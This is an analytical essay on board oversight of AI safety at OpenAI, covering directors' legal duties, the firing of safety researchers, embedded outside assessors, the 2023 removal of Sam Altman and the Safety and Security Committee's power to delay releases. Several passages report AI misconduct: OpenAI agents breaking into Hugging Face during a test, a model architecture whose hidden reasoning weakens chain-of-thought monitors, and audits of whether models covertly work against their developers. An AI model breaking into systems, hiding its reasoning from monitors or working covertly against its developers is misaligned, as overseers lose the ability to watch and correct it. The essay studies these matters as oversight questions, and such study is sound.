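Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) arose from a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell ice cream that killed three people. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its staff. According to the shareholders' complaint, managers had received several reports of contamination and poor hygiene. The board had no committee for food safety, set aside no regular time to discuss it, and had not required managers to report on it. The minutes showed no sign that the warnings had reached the directors.

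Blue Bell argued that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court found this insufficient. It held that safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, and that it could infer from the complaint that the directors had made no good-faith effort to monitor food safety. The court let the suit proceed, and the parties later settled for $60 million.

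The Boeing case (2021) followed two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. Boeing's board had an audit committee, but according to the complaint, neither the committee nor the full board regularly monitored aircraft safety. There was no established process for bringing employees' safety complaints to the directors. After the first crash, the directors relied largely on the chief executive's reassurances. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed claims that the directors had failed to set up a reporting system and had ignored the first crash as a warning to go forward. She gave little weight to the safety information that managers had chosen to pass on, because the board had not required it. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle.

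In both cases the judges decided only that the suits could continue. They took the shareholders' allegations as true, as courts do at that stage, and the cases settled before a trial could test them. Many other suits fail earlier. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed one over the SolarWinds cyberattack, although the board had allegedly gone more than two years without a cybersecurity briefing. The company had assigned the subject to committees, and the court found poor oversight but no bad faith. It also noted that the shareholders had not alleged that the directors let the company break the law.

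Safety is at least as central to a frontier lab as food safety was to Blue Bell. But OpenAI has a safety committee of directors and a written procedure for reviewing models, so a shareholder could hardly claim that it has no system for overseeing safety. A shareholder would have a better chance claiming that directors ignored warnings, especially since California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A director who knowingly let executives ignore the framework would be at greater risk of liability than one who approved a risky launch in good faith.

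California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Directors can no longer say they were unaware of the allegation.

The duty mostly affects how a board organises itself. Directors who put safety on the agenda, take minutes and ask about warnings have met most of it, even if an executive then misleads them. The law gives them a reason to set up reporting channels that bypass the chief executive, but it doesn't guarantee that directors will learn anything useful from them.

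### Employees who go to the directors

Staff who test and monitor models are the most obvious alternative source. In March 2024 OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The Californian law requires large developers to let staff who work on catastrophic risks report dangers anonymously, and to share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. An officer accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive that report. The law also forbids retaliation for certain disclosures to managers and to the government, but doesn't list private safety organisations among the protected recipients.

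An employee who takes concerns to directors may still fear for his job. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, after he had shared a memo criticising the company's security with members of the board. He says OpenAI told him that it fired him rather than warning him because of the memo, according to *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*. OpenAI's main official reason was that he had leaked information in a different document, which he had shared with outside researchers. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. The accounts conflict, and no public document settles which is right.

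A similar dispute began around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to Common Dreams, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

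The three then wrote to the board, with copies to its Safety and Security Committee, the executives' Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They published the letter on 8 October. OpenAI had dismissed them before they sent it, so the letter cannot have caused the dismissals, but they had been raising the same concern internally before then.

The concern was about the ability to read a model's reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act, and monitors can search these steps for signs of deception or sabotage. An ordinary language model passes information through its layers once for each fragment of text it writes. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, GPT-6 Astra can send information from a later layer back to an earlier one before writing anything. It can therefore do more of its reasoning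 without writing it down, and OpenAI's own documentation reports that monitors are substantially less able to follow that reasoning.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Critics worry mainly that later models will take the technique further. A director could hear from an executive that the change is modest and from a researcher that it weakens one of the company's best safeguards, and both could be telling the truth. Directors who hear only the executives' description may not realise that the design choice also affects safety.

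In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to preserve the ability to monitor frontier models, to protect open discussion with outside safety groups, and to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. They wrote that companies should not go ahead with developments that further weaken monitoring as long as they rely on it. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outsiders, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

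OpenAI's research leaders told staff that they "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. Their public statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, is less definite. In it they agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", but did not promise to stop any development. They also said that an investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, that the dismissals were unrelated to raising concerns, and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for doing so. They gave no details of the breach.

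Each researcher reports a different explanation for the firing. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR but never specified what he had said, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety groups, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and that she had already asked it to remove that access. She also says she opened a message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

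OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish for legal reasons, and the fired researchers have an interest in presenting themselves favorably. But the board can easily check one of their claims. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". If so, some directors already knew about the contacts and could compare the company's findings with what they had seen. The public reply came from research leaders and does not mention any review by the directors.

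### Assessors inside the company

Outside assessors don't depend on the chief executive for promotion, so they can report what an employee might be afraid to. But METR's work on the Hugging Face incident showed how hard this is to do quickly. Two METR staff and a researcher from another organisation had two days on site at first and six in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that, because they had so much material, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

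In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will check whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

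METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward), including failures the company's own tests missed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

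These people will see much more than the public does. OpenAI said it would give them unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems when an assessment requires them. METR sets its own priorities within the run it is studying. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo is allowed to publish unfavourable conclusions, and OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it makes the company look bad.

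The assessors still have much less access than an employee. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If an unapproved employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She added that interviews with staff help outsiders find their blind spots. The limits on interviews therefore affect the directors' own problem of not knowing what to ask.

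OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. When OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company, though risks from internal use are among the hardest for outsiders to see.

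OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That defence would be reasonable for a pilot, which is not what Altman promised in September. Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate at all, and none had a good answer.

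None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures, a gap that thezvi considers serious. The closest thing to such a check is a second Transluce assessment, which OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold in early 2027 and which would include information on how test results inform release decisions. If it goes ahead, directors could use it to check whether the executives' account of a launch matches the evidence the executives had.

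The terms quoted in press reports and in OpenAI's announcement provide for publication and for feedback to OpenAI's researchers, but include no right to report to the directors. Financial auditors have that right in listed American companies, where a committee of independent directors hires the outside auditor, sets its pay and receives its reports directly. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could partly make up for the missing right by using its existing power to require reports. It could ask for each assessment without redactions and a list of the documents and interviews that OpenAI refused. OpenAI has not said whether the committee will do this.

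## The removal of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's three independent directors obtained a file of evidence about Sam Altman that he did not know about. On Friday 17 November, they and a fourth director dismissed him as chief executive. By the following Wednesday, Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors were leaving the board.

Much of the detail became public through testimony in Musk v. Altman. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2023, gave a deposition in October 2025 and testified at the trial in May 2026.

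### Nine directors become six

At the start of 2023 the nonprofit's board had nine members. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during the year, and nobody replaced them. Three of the remaining six worked for OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

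Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. This took four votes on the six-member board of November, but it would have taken five at the start of the year, when the board had nine members and D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner would have been one vote short.

Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because removing him had not been feasible. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". As far as his testimony shows, he had nothing to do with the departures that made this possible. He said the directors had left for different reasons, which he no longer remembered.

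### Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. One way is a costly signal, an action that would be too great a sacrifice for someone who did not mean the promise. The paper's example was Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until a competitor released a similar product, giving up an early lead. *Decoding Intentions* contrasted this with the launch of ChatGPT, which it said had led other companies to cut corners.

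That November, The New York Times reported that Altman had complained to Toner about the paper and told colleagues that any criticism from a director carries a lot of weight. Sutskever testified that he remembered the paper mainly as praise for Anthropic, and that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed Toner's departure with Altman and at one point supported it.

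In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), Toner claims that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified that Altman misled another director about whether she wanted Toner removed. Altman said in March 2024 that he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI and that he should have handled the matter with more grace. He did not name her or admit to lying.

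The dispute over the paper was also about control of the board. Without Toner, the board would have had five members, and Sutskever would have held the deciding vote. He could have joined Altman and Brockman in filling the empty seats with Altman's supporters, or joined D'Angelo and McCauley in dismissing Altman. The essayist Gwern Branwen, quoted by Willison (2023), argued that Altman wanted Toner out to gain a temporary majority, which he could then make permanent through new appointments. Branwen was an outsider guessing at Altman's motive, but Altman had some reason to count on Sutskever, who had told him that he supported Toner's departure.

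### The 52-page memo

Toner testified that the decision began with Sutskever, who confided his concerns about Altman to her. Sutskever then spoke to the three independent directors, and either D'Angelo or all three asked him for supporting screenshots. He put them in a 52-page memo, which opened with the claim that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever wrote a second memo criticising Brockman.

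Ilya Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever answered "Termination" when Musk's lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate.

Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reported from the trial that Sutskever spent a year gathering this evidence. In his deposition, however, he described a year of thinking about removing the chief executive, followed by a request for screenshots, most or all of which he got from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

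That dependence on Murati was a weakness. For example, Sutskever wrote that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of an earlier job for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. When Toner repeated the claim in 2024, Y Combinator's founder, Paul Graham, called her description untrue, according to Gizmodo (2024). The memo also covered the dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review by the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), but Sutskever testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through one.

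Sutskever had not spoken to the people he named, and he said several times that it had not occurred to him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to some of them, but he did not know whether they had. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

The memo may still be accurate. Murati later testified to her own experience of the DSB dispute, so the directors had a first-hand witness for that part. But in place of the chief executive, they had relied partly on one of his deputies, whose claims they also needed to check.

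### From the dismissal to the return

The directors had probably decided to fire Altman by Thursday 16 November. Brockman wrote at the time that Murati had heard the news that night, and *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, a summary of the trial evidence, dates the vote to that day. Around noon on Friday, Altman joined a video call from Las Vegas. Sutskever told him that he was fired and that an announcement would follow shortly, and Altman asked how he could help.

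The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its ability to do its job. It gave no examples. The directors appointed Murati as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair, but wanted him to keep his job. Brockman resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki. Microsoft, which had agreed earlier that year to invest about 10 billion dollars, had received almost no notice.

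Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley testified that she and other directors soon heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". By Saturday the board was discussing Altman's return, as several investors pressed for his reinstatement. Press reports said the board agreed in principle to resign but let a deadline pass.

Sutskever testified that the directors also held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. He opposed the merger and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", especially Toner. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner replied on social media that she had not arranged the call and that his memory of the other directors' support was wrong. Sutskever,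 unlike Toner, was under oath, but he was describing other people's opinions two years later.

On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. During the crisis he texted Murati to ask whether things were going "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." Murati had been planning to bring Altman back, but on Sunday night the directors chose Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch, as the new interim chief executive.

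Microsoft announced on Monday that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. The same day, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. About 745 of some 770 employees signed. Murati signed first, according to a summary of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* in 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). Sutskever also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

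Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. It went ahead after Altman returned. Sutskever denied that he had worried about losing his own equity, and his lawyer instructed him not to disclose its value. He testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

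A lawyer for OpenAI told Toner, one of the remaining directors, that the directors could be in breach of their fiduciary duties if the company fell apart. In December 2023 Toner accused OpenAI of using this as an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman, Fortune (2023) reported.

The parties reached an agreement late on Tuesday, 21 November, California time. Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. The old board won some concessions. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

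### Was it a disagreement about safety?

OpenAI's executives denied at the time that a safety disagreement had led to the dismissal. The day after it, Lightcap told staff that the board's decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything related to the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a breakdown in communication. Shear wrote on Monday that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Both men were relying on what they had learned from the directors in those few days.

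A committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

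Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, knew of no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent. But OpenAI published only its own summary, so outsiders cannot compare the conclusions with the evidence. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that there was no written report. Taylor and Summers also got their board seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, and finding that he had to leave would have restarted the crisis.

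The testimony of Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, supports the same conclusion. She said that her criticism was "completely management related", according to Peters (2026). She complained that he created chaos and undermined her in her job by telling one person one thing and another person the opposite. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported that she said she nevertheless wanted him to stay as chief executive. According to the summary of trial evidence that dates the vote, however, she privately supported the board's initial decision while discussing a possible return with Altman.

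Toner and McCauley described broader concerns. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. She was so used to the board not being told things that the ChatGPT launch did not surprise her, and she concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role" (Lopatto, 2026).

McCauley said the board removed Altman because he lied, resisted oversight and drew complaints from senior leaders. She said his behaviour had caused "repeated crisis events" and that other people had begun to copy his dishonesty. She also connected the decision to safety, saying the directors increasingly doubted that the nonprofit could meaningfully oversee the company at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". At the trial, Sutskever also linked Altman's conduct to safety, calling it "not conducive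 to safe AGI".

Altman rejects all of this. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked whether he agreed with the four witnesses who had testified that he lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that when Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so". These general denials do not explain the individual episodes.

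The witnesses' accounts conflict less than they seem to. None of the witnesses claimed that the board had judged a particular model unsafe and dismissed Altman to stop its release. On this narrow point, WilmerHale's conclusion agrees with the former directors' account. Reports in November 2023 linked the dismissal to an internal research breakthrough called Q*, but this does not fit Toner's testimony that there was no single cause.

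Safety may still have been relevant to the removal. If the directors could not believe Altman about a safety review or a colleague's opinion, they could not rely on him about a more dangerous model. When he told Murati that a model did not need a review, he made her job harder and weakened a safety check, so a director could see a safety problem in what was a management problem for her.

The directors have an interest in describing their decision as a matter of safety, which is a better reason for a failed dismissal than a quarrel among executives. But their announcement in 2023, before anyone had sued, already said that Altman's lack of candour had hindered the board in its responsibilities. Much of Sutskever's memo, which accused Altman of lying to his colleagues and setting them against one another, would still have troubled the board of any company. Concern about safety probably made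 the directors less willing to tolerate conduct that they would have objected to anyway.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) how someone can have the right to decide without having much control. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is a good one. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior knows the answer, she chooses for herself. If only the subordinate knows, the superior accepts his recommendation, because choosing blindly could be disastrous.

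The superior's own judgement therefore decides the matter with probability *E*, and the subordinate's with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.9, the subordinate's judgement decides 81 per cent of the time, although the superior has the formal authority. For most of 2023, OpenAI's directors were in a similar position to the superior. The material from Sutskever and Murati raised *E*, and the directors then overruled Altman on whether he should remain chief executive.

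This explains the dismissal better than the reversal, because in the basic model people carry out the project that the superior chooses. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his successor, and investors could refuse to buy shares. Microsoft supplied the computing power that OpenAI needed to train and run its models. It also offered jobs to the staff, who would lose much less by moving with 700 colleagues to a company that already had the computers than by resigning alone and giving up a salary and valuable shares.

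The directors kept their formal authority throughout. After they removed Altman and Brockman from the board, four directors remained. When Sutskever changed sides, the other three still had a majority, and Altman could return only because they agreed to it.

An invented example shows why the same directors might dismiss a chief executive on Friday and take him back on Tuesday. Suppose a director scores each outcome by how well it serves the mission. Replacing the chief executive and keeping the staff scores 100, keeping the old chief executive scores 60, and losing the staff scores 10. If *p* is the probability that the staff will stay after a dismissal, the expected score of dismissing him is 100*p* + 10(1 − *p*). This exceeds 60 only when *p* is above about 56 per cent, so a director whose estimate of *p* fell below that would switch to favouring his return.

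Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", so he presumably thought that *p*, the probability that they would stay, was high. If their letter threatening to resign reduced *p* to 5 per cent, holding out was worth only 14.5. A settlement that brought the chief executive back but included new directors and an investigation might be worth 50, so the director should accept it. The threat could have this effect even if some employees did not mean it, as long as the directors thought most of them might.

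The result also depends on how bad a collapse would be. Sutskever recalled executives telling the directors at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner replied that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but he thought the answer at that time was "definitely 'No'". A director who scored a collapse at 70 instead of 10 would value holding out at 71.5 and refuse to settle.

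Toner's reply outraged many people, but it follows from OpenAI's structure. The nonprofit existed to make AI benefit humanity, whether or not the company survived. If its directors would always give in to save the company, anyone who could threaten the company would control the nonprofit. Even so, in November 2023 the directors had not found that OpenAI's models were about to cause a disaster, and destroying the company over the chief executive's lack of candour would have been hard to justify. Its staff and much of its technology would probably have gone to Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority.

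### Poor preparation and missing reasons

Critics of the board often blame the way it carried out the dismissal. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and said the directors were inexperienced "in board matters". WilmerHale found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned important stakeholders, investigated fully or given Altman a chance to respond. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the board did not foresee that the dismissal would destabilise the company.

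The directors also had no committed successor. Murati wanted Altman back, and two other candidates, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, reportedly turned the board down. The call with Anthropic took place after the dismissal, when the directors had little to bargain with. They would have had a better chance if they had secured a willing successor and spoken to the largest investor beforehand.

But Altman had more support than the board, which explains both its defeat and some of its haste. Every extra person the directors consulted could have warned Altman, who might then have rallied the staff or won back Sutskever's vote. Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to object. The board therefore depended on secrecy, which prevented it from preparing everyone for his departure.

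The directors' silence was a separate mistake. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* observed a few days later that the board's reason for firing Altman was still as confusing as on the first day. Murati testified that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Employees heard directly from Altman and Brockman, while the board offered little more than one phrase about candour.

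The directors would have found it difficult to explain their decision more fully. A board that stops a model's release can point to a test result, but to prove that Altman had not been candid, the directors would have had to publish private messages, most of them from the woman they had just appointed interim chief executive, and defend claims that nobody had checked. They could still have described one or two episodes from their own experience, such as Altman's alleged misstatement of McCauley's views on Toner.

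This probably would not have been enough. Murati and Sutskever knew more about the case against Altman than any other employee, and both signed the letter. Their signatures suggest that people could believe the accusations and still want him back, because they feared losing the company more. So few employees refused to sign that the letter can't have been a good measure of opinion about Altman's honesty. An employee who wanted more caution might reasonably have preferred that Altman work at OpenAI, under a nonprofit, than at Microsoft.

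Good reasons might have worked better on the first afternoon, before the resignations and job offers, than on Monday. The directors' mistakes mattered so much because the directors needed the cooperation of people whom Altman had hired, paid and made rich. With more support, they could have survived a badly written announcement.

A later case suggests that OpenAI's unusual structure wasn't essential to its board's reversal. In November 2026 Nvidia, an ordinary listed company, announced that Jensen Huang had stepped down as chief executive, and then reinstated him. The Mint column *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up* called his departure a removal and said that Nvidia's directors had lost credibility as quickly as OpenAI's. It also pointed to Huang's loyalty to President Trump, so the two reversals may have had quite different causes.

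### The board and its threat afterwards

Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo formed the new board, with Taylor as chair. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024. Altman became a director again in March 2024, when OpenAI published the results of the review. Three others joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the head of the delivery company Instacart.

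These directors knew much more about running large organisations than their predecessors, which addressed one of Sutskever's criticisms. But Rosie Campbell, who had been at OpenAI during the crisis, told the jury she was concerned that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. The safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board almost three years later.

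The directors kept the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, and WilmerHale's finding that the old board had acted within its discretion confirmed it. But a threat of dismissal is credible only if the chief executive believes the dismissal would last, and after November 2023 the threat seemed less credible. Before then, nobody knew how the staff would react to a dismissal. Afterwards, Altman and every future director knew that nearly all of the staff had once taken his side.

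Employees and investors also have more to lose from a crisis, because OpenAI was valued at 852 billion dollars by the time of the trial, about ten times the valuation in the share sale that the dismissal endangered. But many of the people who signed the letter have left, including Murati and Sutskever, and OpenAI now buys computing power from several suppliers. Its staff might not unite behind Altman a second time.

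The old board's failure shows some of what directors would need to make a chief executive's dismissal last. They would need evidence they had checked themselves, a successor who had agreed to serve, and reasons they could give staff the same day. They would also need to know whether the company's suppliers and main investors would continue to support it. A board that can meet these conditions will usually have had months to prepare, so dismissal is a poor way to stop a launch planned for next week. The safety committee's power to delay a release suits that purpose better.

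In a November 2026 interview with The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, Toner said that she would of course vote to remove Altman again and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). Asked whether Altman could be trusted, she said her position was already clear. She added that the world would be in a bad situation if its hopes for the future depended on one person's trustworthiness, so she favours different structures that give more people a say.

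## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its power to delay

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after Altman's return. At first the committee could only advise the board, and Altman was a member. The committee can now halt a release, and OpenAI has promised two state attorneys general that the committee will keep this power. In May 2026 the committee's chair testified that it had formally asked for a delay twice. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, mostly using a model that the company never meant to release.

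### From an advisory group to an independent committee

The original committee had several directors, including Altman, and five senior employees, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and head of security Matt Knight. At least six members therefore worked for the company whose safety they were reviewing. The committee made recommendations to the full board but could not stop anything itself.

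In September 2024, OpenAI replaced this group with a committee that did not include Altman or the employees. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. According to The Decoder, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, the only director to stay on after dismissing Altman in 2023; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, the former general counsel of Sony. Together with the full board, the new committee could delay a release until OpenAI had addressed any safety concerns.

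The committee's authority comes from a written consent of the whole board, dated 15 September 2024. OpenAI had not published the document two years later. Kolter interprets the job broadly. "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here," he told the Associated Press in an interview that Fortune (2025) carried. The committee's four part-time directors could object to a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, or to a chatbot so badly designed that it harms its users' mental health.

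### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervise it. In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After pressure from Kathy Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California, OpenAI instead turned the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit controls.

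The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out Bonta's terms. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection. Her conditions, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), are much the same as Bonta's.

The directors of a PBC normally balance profit against a public benefit. On safety and security, however, the certificate of incorporation of OpenAI's PBC must require its directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Delaware law allows a certificate to change the directors' usual role in this way.

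For the invented company from earlier, a month's delay costs 2 billion dollars and saves 0.2 billion, so an ordinary director would launch. A director who may consider only the mission has to leave out the shareholders' 2 billion, so any real fall in the risk favours waiting. But he may still ask what the company would have done for the mission with the money. If he believes that OpenAI needs the revenue to stay ahead of a less careful rival, he can count the loss of the 2 billion as a harm to humanity. Altman's testimony that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to build safe AI is an argument of this kind.

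The duty also applies only to "safety and security issues", a term that neither the memorandum nor Jennings's list defines. A launch date is both a commercial and a safety decision, so whoever classifies it also decides whether the directors may consider revenue.

Under the memorandum, the committee is also to have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The company and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, must put this right into a contract and give Bonta's office a copy. The public has not seen the contract.

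If a launch needs the committee's approval, it can't go ahead until the committee gives it, but if the committee can only halt launches, a launch goes ahead unless the committee acts. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI last updated six months before the agreements, the executives' decision stands unless the directors reverse it. By contrast, Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's, says the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a model. The memorandum describes the right as "consistent with current practice", but OpenAI has not explained whether that practice required the committee's explicit approval or only gave it a chance to object.

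The committee's power to halt a release is clearer. It may require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Executives therefore can't end an argument by showing that a model scored below a threshold. The memorandum is less clear about models that are still in training or that only OpenAI's staff use. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, so it could presumably demand safeguards for those models too, but the memorandum does not expressly let it stop a training run.

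The committee's chair must be a director of the Foundation and cannot be a director of the company. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as a non-voting observer. He must also receive whatever information the company's directors regularly get, and anything else they receive about safety. These rules keep the company from briefing its own directors without informing him, but they don't help if executives tell neither board.

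### Who could enforce the promises

The memorandum is an agreement between the nonprofit and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Bonta could therefore ask a judge to order OpenAI to keep a promise, such as admitting Kolter to a meeting, but the memorandum sets no penalties. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

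| Provision | Where it has legal force | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | The company's certificate of incorporation | The Foundation, by removing directors; the attorneys general; in principle, shareholders |
| The committee's approval right | A contract between the company and the Foundation | The Foundation, as a party to it; the attorneys general |
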